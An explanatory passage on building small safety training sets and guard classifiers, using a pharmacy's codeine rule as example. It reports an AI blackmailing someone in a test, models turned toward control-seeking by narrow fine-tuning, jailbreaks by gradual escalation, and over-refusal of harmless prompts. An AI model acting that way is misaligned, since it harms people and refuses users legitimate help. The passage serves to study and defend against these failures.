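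Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) built *STAR-1*, a set of 1,000 safety examples, for these models. They collected 529,816 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, which left 40,961. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, received each request with a written policy for the request's category and produced a chain of reasoning and an answer. GPT-4o then scored each result out of ten on safety, use of the right policy and soundness of reasoning. Only 2,368 got full marks on all three. The researchers cut these to 1,000 by repeatedly dropping examples from the most common sources and categories.

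The table shows the average percentage of safe replies on four tests for two reasoning models. SafeChain is an earlier, larger safety set that also includes reasoning.

| Training examples | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 35.8 | 45.4 |
| SafeChain, 1,000 at random | 66.1 | 67.1 |
| SafeChain, all 40,000 | 71.3 | 70.6 |
| STAR-1, 1,000 medium-scoring | 76.0 | 83.9 |
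| STAR-1, 1,000 high-scoring | 90.3 | 93.3 |

Using forty times as much SafeChain data added at most 5 points, while replacing medium-scoring examples (7.7 out of 10 on average) with high-scoring ones added 9 to 14 points. The training did little damage to other abilities. Across maths, coding and science tests, four of the five models lost between 1.1 and 3.0 points, and the largest model gained 1.3.

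Wang and colleagues reported 85% to 94% safe replies, depending on the model, on deliberately deceptive prompts from a collection called WildJailbreak. But when In and colleagues later tested models trained on STAR-1, those models complied with 42% to 52% of such prompts. Much of the gap is probably due to different judging methods. Wang and colleagues used Llama Guard to decide whether a reply was unsafe, whereas In and colleagues had several language models vote on whether the reply complied. A reply can comply with a request without containing anything that Llama Guard flags.

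The same study also suggests that a consistent pattern of reasoning can do as much as such heavy filtering. Its own set, AltTrain, contains about 900 harmful and 100 harmless requests picked at random from SafeChain. In every example, the model restates the problem, explains why the request is or isn't harmful, and then either stops or solves it. Training on AltTrain cut the 7-billion-parameter model's average compliance with harmful requests from 82.2% to 14.3%, compared with 21.3% for STAR-1. On an 8-billion-parameter model, compliance fell to 4.8% with AltTrain and 17.6% with STAR-1.

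Restoring a behaviour that a model once had can take very little data. In one test in *Safety at One Shot* (2026), fine-tuning on data with 500 harmful examples raised the success rate of harmful requests from 1.5% to 98.5%, and then training on a single safety example lowered it to 0%. The researchers picked that example from 10,000 candidates. The likely explanation, given in *DataRx* (2026), is that a model that has become unsafe hasn't necessarily lost its knowledge of safety.

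The pharmacy's codeine rule is different because the model may have no such behaviour to restore. Wang and colleagues kept only requests that nearly everyone considers harmful and left out borderline ones, such as political topics that countries treat differently. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) distinguishes refusing broad categories of harm from learning a boundary inside a wider topic, which is what the pharmacy needs. A thousand examples may be plenty for the first task but too few, or badly chosen, for the second.

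### Refusing harmless requests

Small safety sets often make a model refuse too much. Bianchi and colleagues' model, trained with 2,000 safety examples, responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, such as a question about killing weeds. Most of its safety examples were refusals, and the researchers suspect that it had seen too few harmless prompts of this kind. Training on STAR-1 causes the same problem, especially in small models. In the retest, a model with 1.5 billion parameters refused 64% of harmless prompts after this training, and one with 32 billion refused 9.6%.

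Adding harmless examples helps, but it can undo the safety training. In and colleagues varied their number in AltTrain and tested two models:

| Harmless examples | Harmful requests answered (7B / 8B) | Harmless requests refused (7B / 8B) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 2.3% / 1.6% | 84.4% / 84.8% |
| 10 | 5.6% / 2.1% | 78.0% / 52.0% |
| 50 | 11.2% / 3.7% | 51.6% / 25.2% |
| 100 | 14.3% / 4.8% | 31.6% / 14.0% |
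| 500 | 73.4% / 73.8% | 2.0% / 0.8% |

With 500 harmless examples, both models were nearly as compliant as before any safety training. Enlarging the whole set to 3,000 examples worked better. Both models then refused only 2.4% of harmless requests, and they answered 10.4% and 4.7% of harmful ones. A team whose assistant refuses too much may therefore need more examples of both harmful and harmless requests.

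Those harmless examples were ordinary requests, whereas Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful request in STAR-1 as a harmless one with a similar structure, like the second half of a boundary pair. Adding the 915 rewrites that remained after filtering raised the score for answering harmless prompts from 68.9 to 78.1, averaged over two models, and lowered the safety score from 94.0 to 90.3. This loss of safety was much smaller than AltTrain's with 500 ordinary examples. The studies differ in too many ways to attribute this to the near-misses alone, but near-misses are less likely to teach the model to answer everything.

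Even with 915 near-misses, the problem shrank by less than a third. The pharmacy has an advantage because its assistant handles a narrow range of requests, so the team can write near-misses for those customers actually send.

### Long conversations, agent tasks and later training

Most small sets contain single requests with single answers, but customers often reach their real request after several turns. Models trained on such sets can still handle some conversation. With no dialogues in its training data, LIMA's model failed on 15 of 42 turns. After the researchers added 30 dialogues, it failed on one of 46. These were failures to follow the conversation, and safety is harder to maintain over several turns.

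A user can sometimes get around a refusal by starting with an innocent question and escalating gradually, building on the model's own replies. In the AltTrain study, reasoning models gave harmful responses to this method 52.5% of the time before training, 22.5% after training on STAR-1 and 15% after training on AltTrain. Training on single requests therefore carries over to conversations, but only partly. The pharmacy's training set should include some conversations in which a customer first asks about side effects and requests codeine without a prescription only at the end.

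An agent can also break a rule that nobody mentioned. If the assistant can place orders, for example, it might reuse an expired prescription to complete one. The tests of STAR-1 and AltTrain measured replies, so they don't show whether either set would prevent this. *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports that training on situations close to its test of harmful agent behaviour lowered the rate of that behaviour on the test but made no difference on separate automated audits. Anthropic calls such training risky because it makes the test worse at detecting a problem that is still there.

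Later training can also erase a new behaviour. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026), fine-tuning on harmless data could remove the trained behaviour while leaving the model's general abilities intact, so ordinary performance tests would not have revealed the loss. *GR-SAP* (2026) found that making safety examples about 10% of later training data was enough to keep a model safe. At that rate, if the pharmacy updates its assistant with 5,000 new examples, about 500 should be safety examples, which may be more than the pharmacy originally wrote.

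### When a narrow lesson spreads

In 2025 researchers found that fine-tuning models on a small, narrow set of insecure code made them behave badly in conversations unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes it as appearing across model families, sizes and training methods, and in different forms. Training on insecure code tends to produce models that seek control and violate privacy, while training on bad advice produces models that recommend harmful things directly.

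The original researchers also ran a control in which they presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, and most of the broad misbehaviour went away. The answers were unchanged, so what the model learned must have depended partly on their apparent purpose.

Researchers still disagree about why narrow data has such broad effects. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), bad data from four unrelated subjects pushes a model towards the same "persona", a pattern of activations that exists before fine-tuning. Suppressing that pattern during training cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Spreading a fixed number of bad examples over more subjects made the misalignment worse. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that misalignment varies between questions and that a model's activations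 before fine-tuning help predict where it will appear.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is more sceptical. A few good examples at first seemed to repair a misaligned model almost immediately, but much of this effect depended on the length of the responses. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could misalign and repair the model repeatedly. They conclude that the effect is more brittle than earlier work suggested. This is a concern for a team with 50 demonstrations, because a small set has few other examples to offset an accidental property like length.

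These experiments mostly used bad answers, so they don't show that well-meant refusals would corrupt a pharmacy's assistant. But training on examples in which the assistant dodges questions about codeine might well make it evasive about refunds too. The team should run the same broad set of unrelated requests before and after training, because testing only afterwards can't show which behaviours the model already had.

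### Adding reasons to the examples

Example responses can fit more than one lesson, and stating a reason can make the intended one clearer. Kim and Kim (2026) tested this in *Refuse without Refusal* with 256 safety examples and 1,024 general ones. They split each refusal into a stock sentence, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and the reason that followed, then trained models on different combinations. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, and its last column shows two separate tests.

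| Training answers contain | Harmless look-alikes answered | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stock sentence only | 46% | 3%, 2% |
| Stock sentence and reason | 40% | 2%, 2% |
| Reason only | 65% | 2%, 6% |
| Reason that names the request | 75% | 4%, 5% |

Giving a reason helped only when the stock sentence was left out. A model trained on both refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, while a model trained on reasons alone gave instructions. Reasons that named the forbidden act worked better than phrases like "this kind of behaviour". However, a few more harmful requests got through.

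The model seems to associate the stock sentence with particular words. When the researchers added it only to the 51 or so training answers whose requests contained "drug", the model answered 70% of harmless questions containing that word, down from 80%. That is a difference of only five questions out of 50, but it would be a problem for an assistant used in a pharmacy. Even a polite fixed opening, "Thank you for asking!", reduced the share of harmless requests the model answered from 65% to 45%.

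De la Fuente and Conmy found a similar effect with a behaviour unrelated to safety. They trained a model to box its answers to maths questions, then checked whether it also boxed its answers to other questions. After training on examples alone, it did so 10.3% of the time. When every training answer began by stating that the model always boxes its final answer, the rate rose to 94.5%. But a neutral sentence that didn't mention boxes still raised it to 62.5%, and the researchers can't explain why. In both studies, adding a repeated sentence made the behaviour spread further than the examples alone did, which helps if the behaviour is meant to be a general rule but does harm if it is a refusal. Some of the benefit people attribute to reasons may therefore come from repetition.

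Anthropic's results on agents are harder to explain that way. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a summary of the company's work, reports a test in which Claude has an opportunity to blackmail someone. Training on good responses reduced the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%, and adding ethical deliberation to those responses reduced it to 3%. About 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude advised users on ethical dilemmas worked as well as 85 million tokens of data imitating the test. Three million tokens is still thousands of conversations of ordinary length, which is small only by a large developer's standards.

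Anthropic has also tried "model spec midtraining", which trains a model on many synthetic documents about what its rules are and why they exist before training it on any demonstrations. For the pharmacy, these documents would explain the country's prescription law.

Including reasoning in the training examples makes some models safer and others less safe. When Wang and colleagues removed the reasoning from STAR-1, the safety score of their smallest reasoning model fell from 90.3 to 54.1, but the score of an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B, which answers without a chain of thought, rose from 91.4 to 97.7. De la Fuente and Conmy found that reasons written by another model taught a behaviour more strongly than reasons the student model wrote itself, but did more damage to its general ability. Mixing in the student's own answers to unrelated requests prevented most of the damage. *STAR-S* (2026) has the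 model write its own reasoning about the safety rules, then keeps only the examples in which the model refuses a harmful request or answers a harmless one.

For the forbidden message in the pharmacy's codeine pair, the demonstration might read, "Codeine is available here only with a valid prescription, because people can become dependent on it. Your doctor can decide whether you need more." For the permitted message, it would explain how to request a renewal that day. The team should vary the wording across demonstrations so that they share only the prescription rule.

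## Recognising when a small set has taught the wrong rule

A guard can get every training label right and still have learned the wrong rule. Suppose all the forbidden messages in the pharmacy's set contain the word "without" and none of the allowed ones do. A guard that checks only for "without" makes no mistakes on that set, but it also blocks a customer who asks for cough syrup without sugar. Researchers call this shortcut learning. Adding labels removes some shortcuts but not others, so the team needs to know which kind the guard has learned.

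### Rules that fit by chance

Many irrelevant features will fit a few separately chosen examples by chance, which is why boundary pairs are so informative. If 10,000 irrelevant features each appear in a random half of messages, about 20 of them will perfectly separate five violations from five acceptable messages. Each extra label halves that number, so with 20 balanced labels there is a 2% chance that any feature still fits.

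Twenty labels are enough only if the learner considers single features and requires a perfect fit. If it accepts up to two errors, about four of the 10,000 features would fit by chance. If it considers pairs of features, it has about 50 million to choose from, and about three rules of the form "both of these are present" would fit all 20 labels by chance.

An accidental rule depends on the particular sample. If the team trains a second classifier on 20 other labels, it will probably learn a different accidental rule, and the two classifiers will disagree about new messages.

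### Features that accompany real violations

If the team finds its violations by searching for one brand of codeine tablet and takes its acceptable messages from general traffic, every violation will name the brand and hardly any acceptable message will. The rule "a message is a violation if it names the brand" will then fit the data, and collecting more violations with the same search won't change that.

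Random sampling gives only limited protection against shortcuts. If 95% of real violations name the brand, there is a 13% chance that all of 40 random violations will name it. For a feature that appears in half of violations, the chance is less than one in a trillion. Training on a new sample probably won't expose the brand shortcut, because most of the new violations will name the brand too. A sign of the shortcut is that changing only the brand name changes the guard's verdict.

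The source of the messages can also become a shortcut. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) studied classifiers that detect malicious prompts, leaving out one dataset at a time to see which internal features still worked. Shortcuts tied to particular datasets made up 28% of the top features for Llama 3.1 8B and 44% for Gemma 3 27B. Most came from datasets that contained only malicious or only harmless prompts. Similarly, if the pharmacy took all its violations from complaint emails and all its acceptable messages from the chat window, a probe could score well by recognising an email signature.

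Words for groups of people are the best-documented shortcut in safety classifiers. They appear so often in abuse that a classifier can learn to treat the words themselves as violations. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) selected sentences containing neutral words for marginalised groups from one widely used dataset and found that 85% were labelled "hateful". It also tested five commercial moderation services in 2024. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, although only 200 were toxic. Replacing a word for a majority group with "gay" raised the hate score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1.

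Current language models do much better on average, but they can still apply different rules to different groups. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four models on sentences that were identical except for the group named. All four scored above 0.95 on balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on hateful and acceptable examples. Most differences between groups in false positives disappeared once the sentences were identical. But two models missed hate about women more often than the same hate about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points.

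The models' explanations suggest why. Hy4 Preview, the model with the larger gap, treated "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike but classed the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. Adding a definition that listed sex as a protected characteristic reduced the gaps to 6.7 and 2.6 points, but both reductions could be due to chance. Nobody had trained these models on a small set for this task, so a shortcut can also come from the model a team starts with.

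Part of the problem with dialect is in the labels. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews a 2019 study in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. Annotators who were told a tweet's likely dialect were less inclined to label it offensive. Testing against the original labels can't reveal this error, because the classifier's outputs match them.

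More recent systems still have trouble with dialect and community language. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, were about 4% less accurate at matching human preferences on African American Language. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight language models and guards on slurs that the targeted communities sometimes use with pride. Their agreement with community members was poor (kappa between −0.10 and 0.30), and was worst for a slur reclaimed by Black communities. One guard, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use, though its developers designed it for chatbot requests, not social media posts. The language models included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which are now old, so newer ones may do better.

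### Violations that never appeared

Suppose requests to use a forged prescription make up 2% of the pharmacy's violations. The probability that 50 random violations include no such request is 0.98^50, or about 0.36. The team would need 149 random violations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the policy has ten clauses this rare, a random sample of 50 violations will, on average, contain no examples for three or four of them.

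The test score may not show the gap. If 2% of the violations in the test set involve a forged prescription, a guard that misses all of them but catches every other violation has a recall of 0.98. Collecting examples from one source makes such gaps more likely. The Arabic classifier, for example, learned from tweets about sectarian hatred and lost much of its ability to recognise other kinds of hatred. The team can find the gap by counting how many labels it has for each clause.

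A written policy can also leave something out. The definition that Wang and Song added to the prompt listed national and ethnic origin but not immigration status. With this definition, Hy4's excess misses for hate about immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. It missed 13 statements it had caught without the definition, on the grounds that "immigrants are not listed among the protected groups". A model may therefore treat a list of examples as complete. If the pharmacy's policy names codeine and two other medicines, it should state whether the rule covers every prescription medicine.

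### Classifiers that fit equally well and disagree

A set with none of these flaws may still fit several rules. Training is underspecified if it can produce many classifiers that do about equally well on an ordinary test but behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained 100 versions of BERT to decide whether one sentence follows from another, varying only the random seed, a number that determines arbitrary choices such as a model's starting values.

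All 100 versions scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the ordinary test. The researchers then ran stress tests designed to catch particular shortcuts, such as assuming that one sentence follows from another if most of its words appear in the other. Scores varied far more on a test where that assumption fails, and on most of the other stress tests. A version's rank on the ordinary test barely predicted its rank on the shared-words test (a correlation of 0.07), so picking the version with the best ordinary score would not have reliably found the one with the best rule.

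The researchers found the same problem in models that predict acute kidney injury from hospital records. Doctors order extra blood tests for patients who need closer monitoring, so a model can use the pattern of tests as a substitute for the patient's condition. When the researchers changed the recorded time of day and removed tests that weren't directly relevant, two models that differed only in their random seeds changed many of their decisions, mostly in different cases. A model trained without the time information, a possible shortcut, did equally well on the ordinary test.

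The pharmacy can look for this problem without buying labels. Suppose it trains five classifiers with different seeds and runs them all on one day's 10,000 messages. When classifiers disagree about whether a message is allowed, some of them must be wrong. Even if the majority is always right, the number of wrong verdicts is at least the number of minority votes:

| Verdicts | Messages | Wrong verdicts, at least |
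|---|---:|---:|
| All five agree | 9,700 | 0 |
| Four against one | 200 | 200 |
| Three against two | 100 | 200 |

That makes at least 400 wrong verdicts, or an average of 80 per classifier, on a day with only 100 violations. The true number could be much higher, because all five may have learned the brand shortcut and made the same mistakes.

### The choice and order of examples in a prompt

The results of few-shot prompting also depend on arbitrary choices. Mozes and colleagues found that PaLM's few-shot scores varied a lot with the particular examples in the prompt. *Order Matters* (2025) cites a 2021 study in which reordering the same examples could shift GPT-3's accuracy by tens of percentage points, and a 2022 study in which a bad order reduced accuracy almost to the level of guessing.

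Newer models still show some of this sensitivity. *SMMILE* (2025), a set of medical questions with images, found that models gave too much weight to the examples nearest the end of the prompt. The choice of examples still mattered in 2026, when models in the Bluesky test flagged too much if the prompt contained the most similar past decisions instead of typical ones. It is less clear how much order matters to a current guard that also reads a full written policy.

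The pharmacy can measure how much the order of examples affects its own guard. Twelve examples can go in 479 million orders, but trying ten random orders on the same 1,000 unlabelled messages will show how often verdicts change. If many change, the team can use the majority verdict from several orders, or remove the examples and write what they show into the policy.

### One person's reading of the policy

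Suppose one pharmacist writes and labels all 80 training messages. She thinks people who ask which neighbouring countries sell codeine over the counter are trying to get round the rules, so she labels such questions "not allowed". A colleague would call them ordinary travel questions. As with a panel of only three annotators, the labels look consistent, and a test that she also wrote won't reveal the disagreement.

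Mozes and colleagues warn that sets written by one person may contain more unintended bias because fewer people review the policy. They add that small sets are easier to check and correct. For their own set of 150 answers to questions on controversial topics, one expert wrote the material, then that expert and two others labelled it. Using several labellers catches disputed labels, but it can't supply cases the writer didn't think of.

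A labeller's beliefs can also influence the boundary. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* describes a 2022 study in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic. If one such annotator labelled a whole set, the classifier would learn those judgements as the policy.

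A large set can also depend on one person if that person wrote most of the messages. Hartmann and colleagues cite a hate-speech dataset in which one Twitter user wrote 70% of the sexist tweets and 90% of the racist ones. A classifier could do well on it by recognising that user's style.

### Five checks, starting with the cheapest

**Retraining** needs no new labels. In the 200-label plan, the pharmacy can split its 140 training labels at random into two sets of 70, train a classifier on each and compare their verdicts on unlabelled messages. The result will look somewhat worse than it would for the real guard, which learns from all 140. Changing the seed is quicker, but it doesn't work for every method. A standard linear probe has a single best solution for a given set of labels, so it will give essentially the same answer with every seed, and the team has to change which labels it trains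 on instead.

**Swapping irrelevant details** takes almost as little work, because the original label still applies. Rewriting each of 20 confirmed violations with five codeine brands produces 100 tests. The team should swap one codeine brand for another, since substituting an ordinary painkiller could turn a violation into an acceptable message. The team can also rewrite messages in local slang or with spelling mistakes.

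*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for details to swap. A language model proposes surface patterns without seeing the labels and writes a short program to detect each one. The system keeps patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. It then edits each pattern out of some examples, preserving the meaning, and checks whether the classifier's prediction changes. On the sentence task that D'Amour and colleagues used, BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa, a similar model, on six. On sentiment classification, the system found patterns associated with the labels, but the classifiers relied on none of them. A suspicious pattern in the training set is therefore a reason to test the guard, but doesn't prove that the guard uses it.

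*UNMASK* searched 5,000 examples for patterns. With 140 labels, the pharmacy's team can list suspicious patterns by hand and do only the editing step.

The team should also change the detail that does matter and see whether the verdict changes. When Helbling and colleagues showed models pairs of safe and unsafe images, the most common mistake was to call both safe, even though the prompt contained the policy. The share of pairs a model gets right may add little, because Wang and Song found that they could predict it almost exactly from the model's accuracy on single examples. The team will learn more by reading the failed pairs and looking for what they have in common.

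**A functional test suite** groups short, clear cases by the ability they test, so a weakness in one area shows even when the average score is good. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck*, the best-known suite for hate speech. They drew 59 candidate abilities from earlier research and interviews with 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate, then kept 29 that they could test with clear labels. Eighteen of the tests cover kinds of hate, and the other 11 contain acceptable sentences that resemble hate. Five annotators judged each of the 3,728 cases in the final suite.

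The table shows the share of cases that two of the original systems classified correctly. One was a BERT model trained on a public hate-speech dataset, and the other was SiftNinja, a commercial service.

| Test | Example | BERT | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Open hatred | "I hate [group]." | 88.6% | 7.9% |
| Negated hate | "No [group] deserves to die." | 12.8% | 96.2% |
| Neutral mention | "I live with two [group]." | 20.6% | 100% |
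| Positive mention | "I love [group]." | 21.7% | 100% |
| Quoting hate to criticise it | "Statements like '[group] are scum' are deeply hurtful." | 26.6% | 79.8% |

BERT seems to have learned to flag any mention of a group, while SiftNinja flagged almost nothing. A suite of only hateful cases would have favoured BERT, and one of only acceptable cases would have favoured SiftNinja.

Models have improved on these tests, but unevenly. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), Llama 3 got 94% of the quotation cases wrong. In Wang and Song's test, MiniMax M3.1 Flash got 27 of 173 (16%) wrong. HateCheck has been public since 2020, so current models may have seen some of its cases in training. A high score is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be.

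A suite written for one setting also needs changes before it is used in another. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) left out reclaimed slurs and harmless words that look like slurs, because most of its languages had no direct equivalents. The pharmacy will have to write its own suite, with tests for cases such as renewal requests, slang and customers who quote a rule to ask about it.

**Writing cases for every policy clause** takes more of the pharmacists' time, because they write a boundary pair for each one. *HaloGuard 1.0* has a useful way to plan these cases. For each kind of harm, its policy lists the words that harmful and legitimate messages share and the legitimate uses most likely to cause confusion. For arson, the shared words include "accelerant" and the legitimate uses include fire investigation. For forged prescriptions, the pharmacy might list "signature" and "stamp" as shared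 words, and a customer asking why the pharmacy rejected a genuine prescription as a legitimate use.

A policy with 25 clauses needs 50 cases. These will reveal any clause that the guard ignores completely, but if the guard misses half of a clause's violations, there is a 50% chance that a single case won't reveal the problem. Estimating the miss rate with a useful confidence interval takes many more cases.

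**Asking someone who didn't write the training set to break the rule** comes last, because that person needs to know what the guard seems to have learned. If the earlier checks suggest that it blocks any message containing "codeine" and "without", they write violations that avoid those words and acceptable messages that contain both. They should label each message before seeing whether the guard blocks it.

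Mozes and colleagues tested PaLM on tricky offensive messages from a similar exercise, in which crowd workers tried to write offensive sentences that a classifier would label as safe. With a few examples in its prompt, PaLM scored an F1 of 0.89 on ordinary offensive messages and 0.67 on the tricky ones, even though the workers had been trying to fool a different classifier. The pharmacy can add some of its colleague's messages to the training set, but it should keep the rest for testing.

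## Deciding how many labels the test needs

Checks like these can show that a guard has learned a wrong rule, but not how often it will be wrong on real traffic. To estimate its error rate, the pharmacy needs labelled messages that it has kept out of training, and often more of them than it trained on. Mozes and colleagues trained a good classifier on 80 labels. But a classifier that made no errors on 80 test messages could still have an error rate of 3.7%.

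### What a test without errors can prove

Suppose the guard is right on all of *n* random messages. If its true error rate is *p*, the probability of such a result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this probability falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, if the guard makes no errors on n labelled messages, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. A claim that the guard is wrong on less than 0.1% of messages therefore needs about 3,000 labels and no errors. With one error it needs about 4,700 labels, and with two about 6,300.

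The guard's true error rate also has to be much lower than the claimed limit for it to have a good chance of passing. If the true rate is 0.05%, half the limit, the guard has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 messages without an error. At 0.01%, the chance is 74%.

The bound applies only to the kind of message the team sampled. At 1% prevalence, 3,000 random messages contain about 30 violations. If the guard catches all 30, that shows only that it misses less than about 10% of violations. To show that it misses less than 0.1% of them, the team would need 3,000 violations, which means labelling about 300,000 random messages.

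### Why recall costs so much to measure

Most guards make some errors, so the team needs an interval around the measured rate. The Wilson interval works well for small samples. If the guard catches a share *p̂* of *n* violations, the 95% interval is

(*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

If the guard catches 45 of 50 violations, its measured recall is 0.90, and the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0.79 to 0.96. The simpler textbook interval, *p̂* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), is unreliable when recall is near 0 or 1. If the guard catches all 50, the textbook interval has zero width, while the Wilson interval runs from 0.93 to 1.

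Finding those 50 violations by random labelling takes about 5,000 labels. Narrowing the interval to about five percentage points either side takes 140 violations, or 14,000 random labels. Estimating precision takes far fewer labels because every message the guard flags counts towards the sample, so labelling 50 flagged messages gives a sample of 50.

### Sampling where the errors are

The team can save labels with stratified sampling, which means dividing the traffic into groups, sampling each group at its own rate and weighting the results by group size. The 200-label plan did this with 30 test messages from the 278 that the guard flags each day and 30 from the 9,722 that it allows. If nine of the 30 flagged test messages are real violations, the guard catches about 278 × 9/30, or 83, a day. If none of the 30 allowed test messages is a violation, violations could still make up as much as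 9.5% of all allowed messages, so the guard could be missing up to 924 a day. Its recall could then be anywhere from 8% to 100%.

More labels in the allowed pile would help most, especially if the team can tell which allowed messages are likely to be errors. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combine piles with unequal sampling inside each pile. Their estimate of the error rate is

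Σⱼ *w*ⱼ × (average of *z* × *p*ⱼ/*q*ⱼ over the labels in pile *j*)

Here *w*ⱼ is the pile's share of traffic, and *z* is 1 if the classifier was wrong and 0 if it was right. *p*ⱼ is the chance of drawing the message at random from its pile, and *q*ⱼ is the chance the team gave it. The ratio *p*ⱼ/*q*ⱼ corrects for the unequal sampling, so a message given five times its random chance gets a weight of one fifth.

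On a handwriting classifier with an error rate of 1%, 100 labels chosen this way gave an estimate as accurate as about 900 random ones. The gain was usually smaller. On a breast-cancer dataset, sampling by the classifier's scores alone did slightly worse than random sampling, and adding piles made it 1.65 times as efficient as random sampling. On another set of handwritten digits, adding piles lowered the efficiency from 3.4 times that of random sampling to 2.2 times. These figures are for overall error. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) adapts the approach to measures such as F1 on rare categories, and *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) updates the sampling chances after each batch of labels.

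Without the weights, choosing hard test cases gives the wrong answer. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, point out that a test on the examples a model is least certain about will probably overestimate its errors, because those examples are harder than average. Their method draws examples one at a time, favouring those with a high expected error. If the *m*th of *M* labels comes from a pool of *N* with probability *q*, its weight is

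*v* = 1 + (*N* − *M*)/(*N* − *m*) × (1/((*N* − *m* + 1)*q*) − 1)

When every remaining example has the same chance of being picked, *q* is 1/(*N* − *m* + 1) and the weight is 1, as in an ordinary test. In a large pool, the weight is roughly 1/(*Nq*).

It is hard to predict where the guard's errors are. Sampling by the guard's own score will rarely select a violation that the guard confidently allows. When it does, that message gets a very large weight and the estimate jumps. Kossen and colleagues therefore advise against relying on the tested model to predict its own errors, unless computing power is very limited. They use a separate "surrogate" model, ideally of a different type, and retrain it as test labels arrive. The pharmacy could use a large language model with the written policy as the surrogate, and give a higher chance of selection to messages on which it disagrees with the guard.

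### Many machine labels and a few human ones

The same language model can also label every message. Its labels may be biased, but a small set of human labels can measure the bias and remove it. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) turned this idea into a general method. With *N* machine labels and *n* human ones, the estimate is

(average machine label on the *N* messages) + (average of human minus machine label on the *n* messages)

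Suppose the guard flags 8,000 messages in a month, and the team wants to know what share are real violations. A language model judges all of them, and a pharmacist labels a random 200:

| | Model: violation | Model: acceptable | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pharmacist: violation | 56 | 4 | 60 |
| Pharmacist: acceptable | 16 | 124 | 140 |
| Total | 72 | 128 | 200 |

The model marks 36% of these 200 as violations, and the pharmacist marks 30%. If the model marks 35% of the other 7,800 as violations, the corrected estimate is 35% + (30% − 36%) = 29%.

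The variance of the estimate is the variance of the machine labels divided by *N*, plus the variance of the differences divided by *n*. Here that gives a margin of error of 4.4 points, compared with 6.4 for the pharmacist's labels alone. The pharmacist would have to label about 410 messages to match that margin without the machine labels. The team can reduce the margin further by taking a weighted average of the corrected estimate and the pharmacist's own 30%. The best weight for the corrected estimate is 0.73, which cuts the margin to 4.0 points and makes the result as precise as about 495 of the pharmacist's labels used alone, though the pharmacist labelled only 200.

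Having the model judge more messages would add little. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that machine labels can multiply the value of randomly chosen human labels by at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the two. In the example ρ² is 0.61, so 200 human labels with machine labels added are worth at most about 515 human labels alone. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, express the same limit as the reduction in human labels needed, which is about ρ², or 61% here, when machine labels are plentiful. They also found that comparisons of translation systems were generally more precise when both systems were scored on the same texts. A team choosing between two guards should likewise test both on the same messages.

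Dorner and colleagues show that a machine judge no more accurate than the model under test can at most double the value of the human labels. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit is fourfold. The pharmacy may benefit from this higher limit, since it can use a large model to judge a small, cheap guard. However, a judge that agrees with the pharmacist 99% of the time may still save no labels. If 1% of messages are unacceptable, a judge can reach that agreement by calling every message acceptable.

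Rare violations can still make the calculated interval misleadingly narrow. If the pharmacist and the judge agree on all 200 messages in a random sample of traffic, the measured correction is zero. By the rule of three, they could nonetheless disagree on up to 1.5% of all messages, which is more than the share of violations. Gao and colleagues warn that the usual intervals rely on approximations that can fail in small samples.

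### How often to pay for the expensive judge

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, calculate what share of examples the expensive judge should label on a fixed budget. If the cheap judge labels everything, the best fixed share is

√((cheap cost / expensive cost) × *E* / (*V* − *E*))

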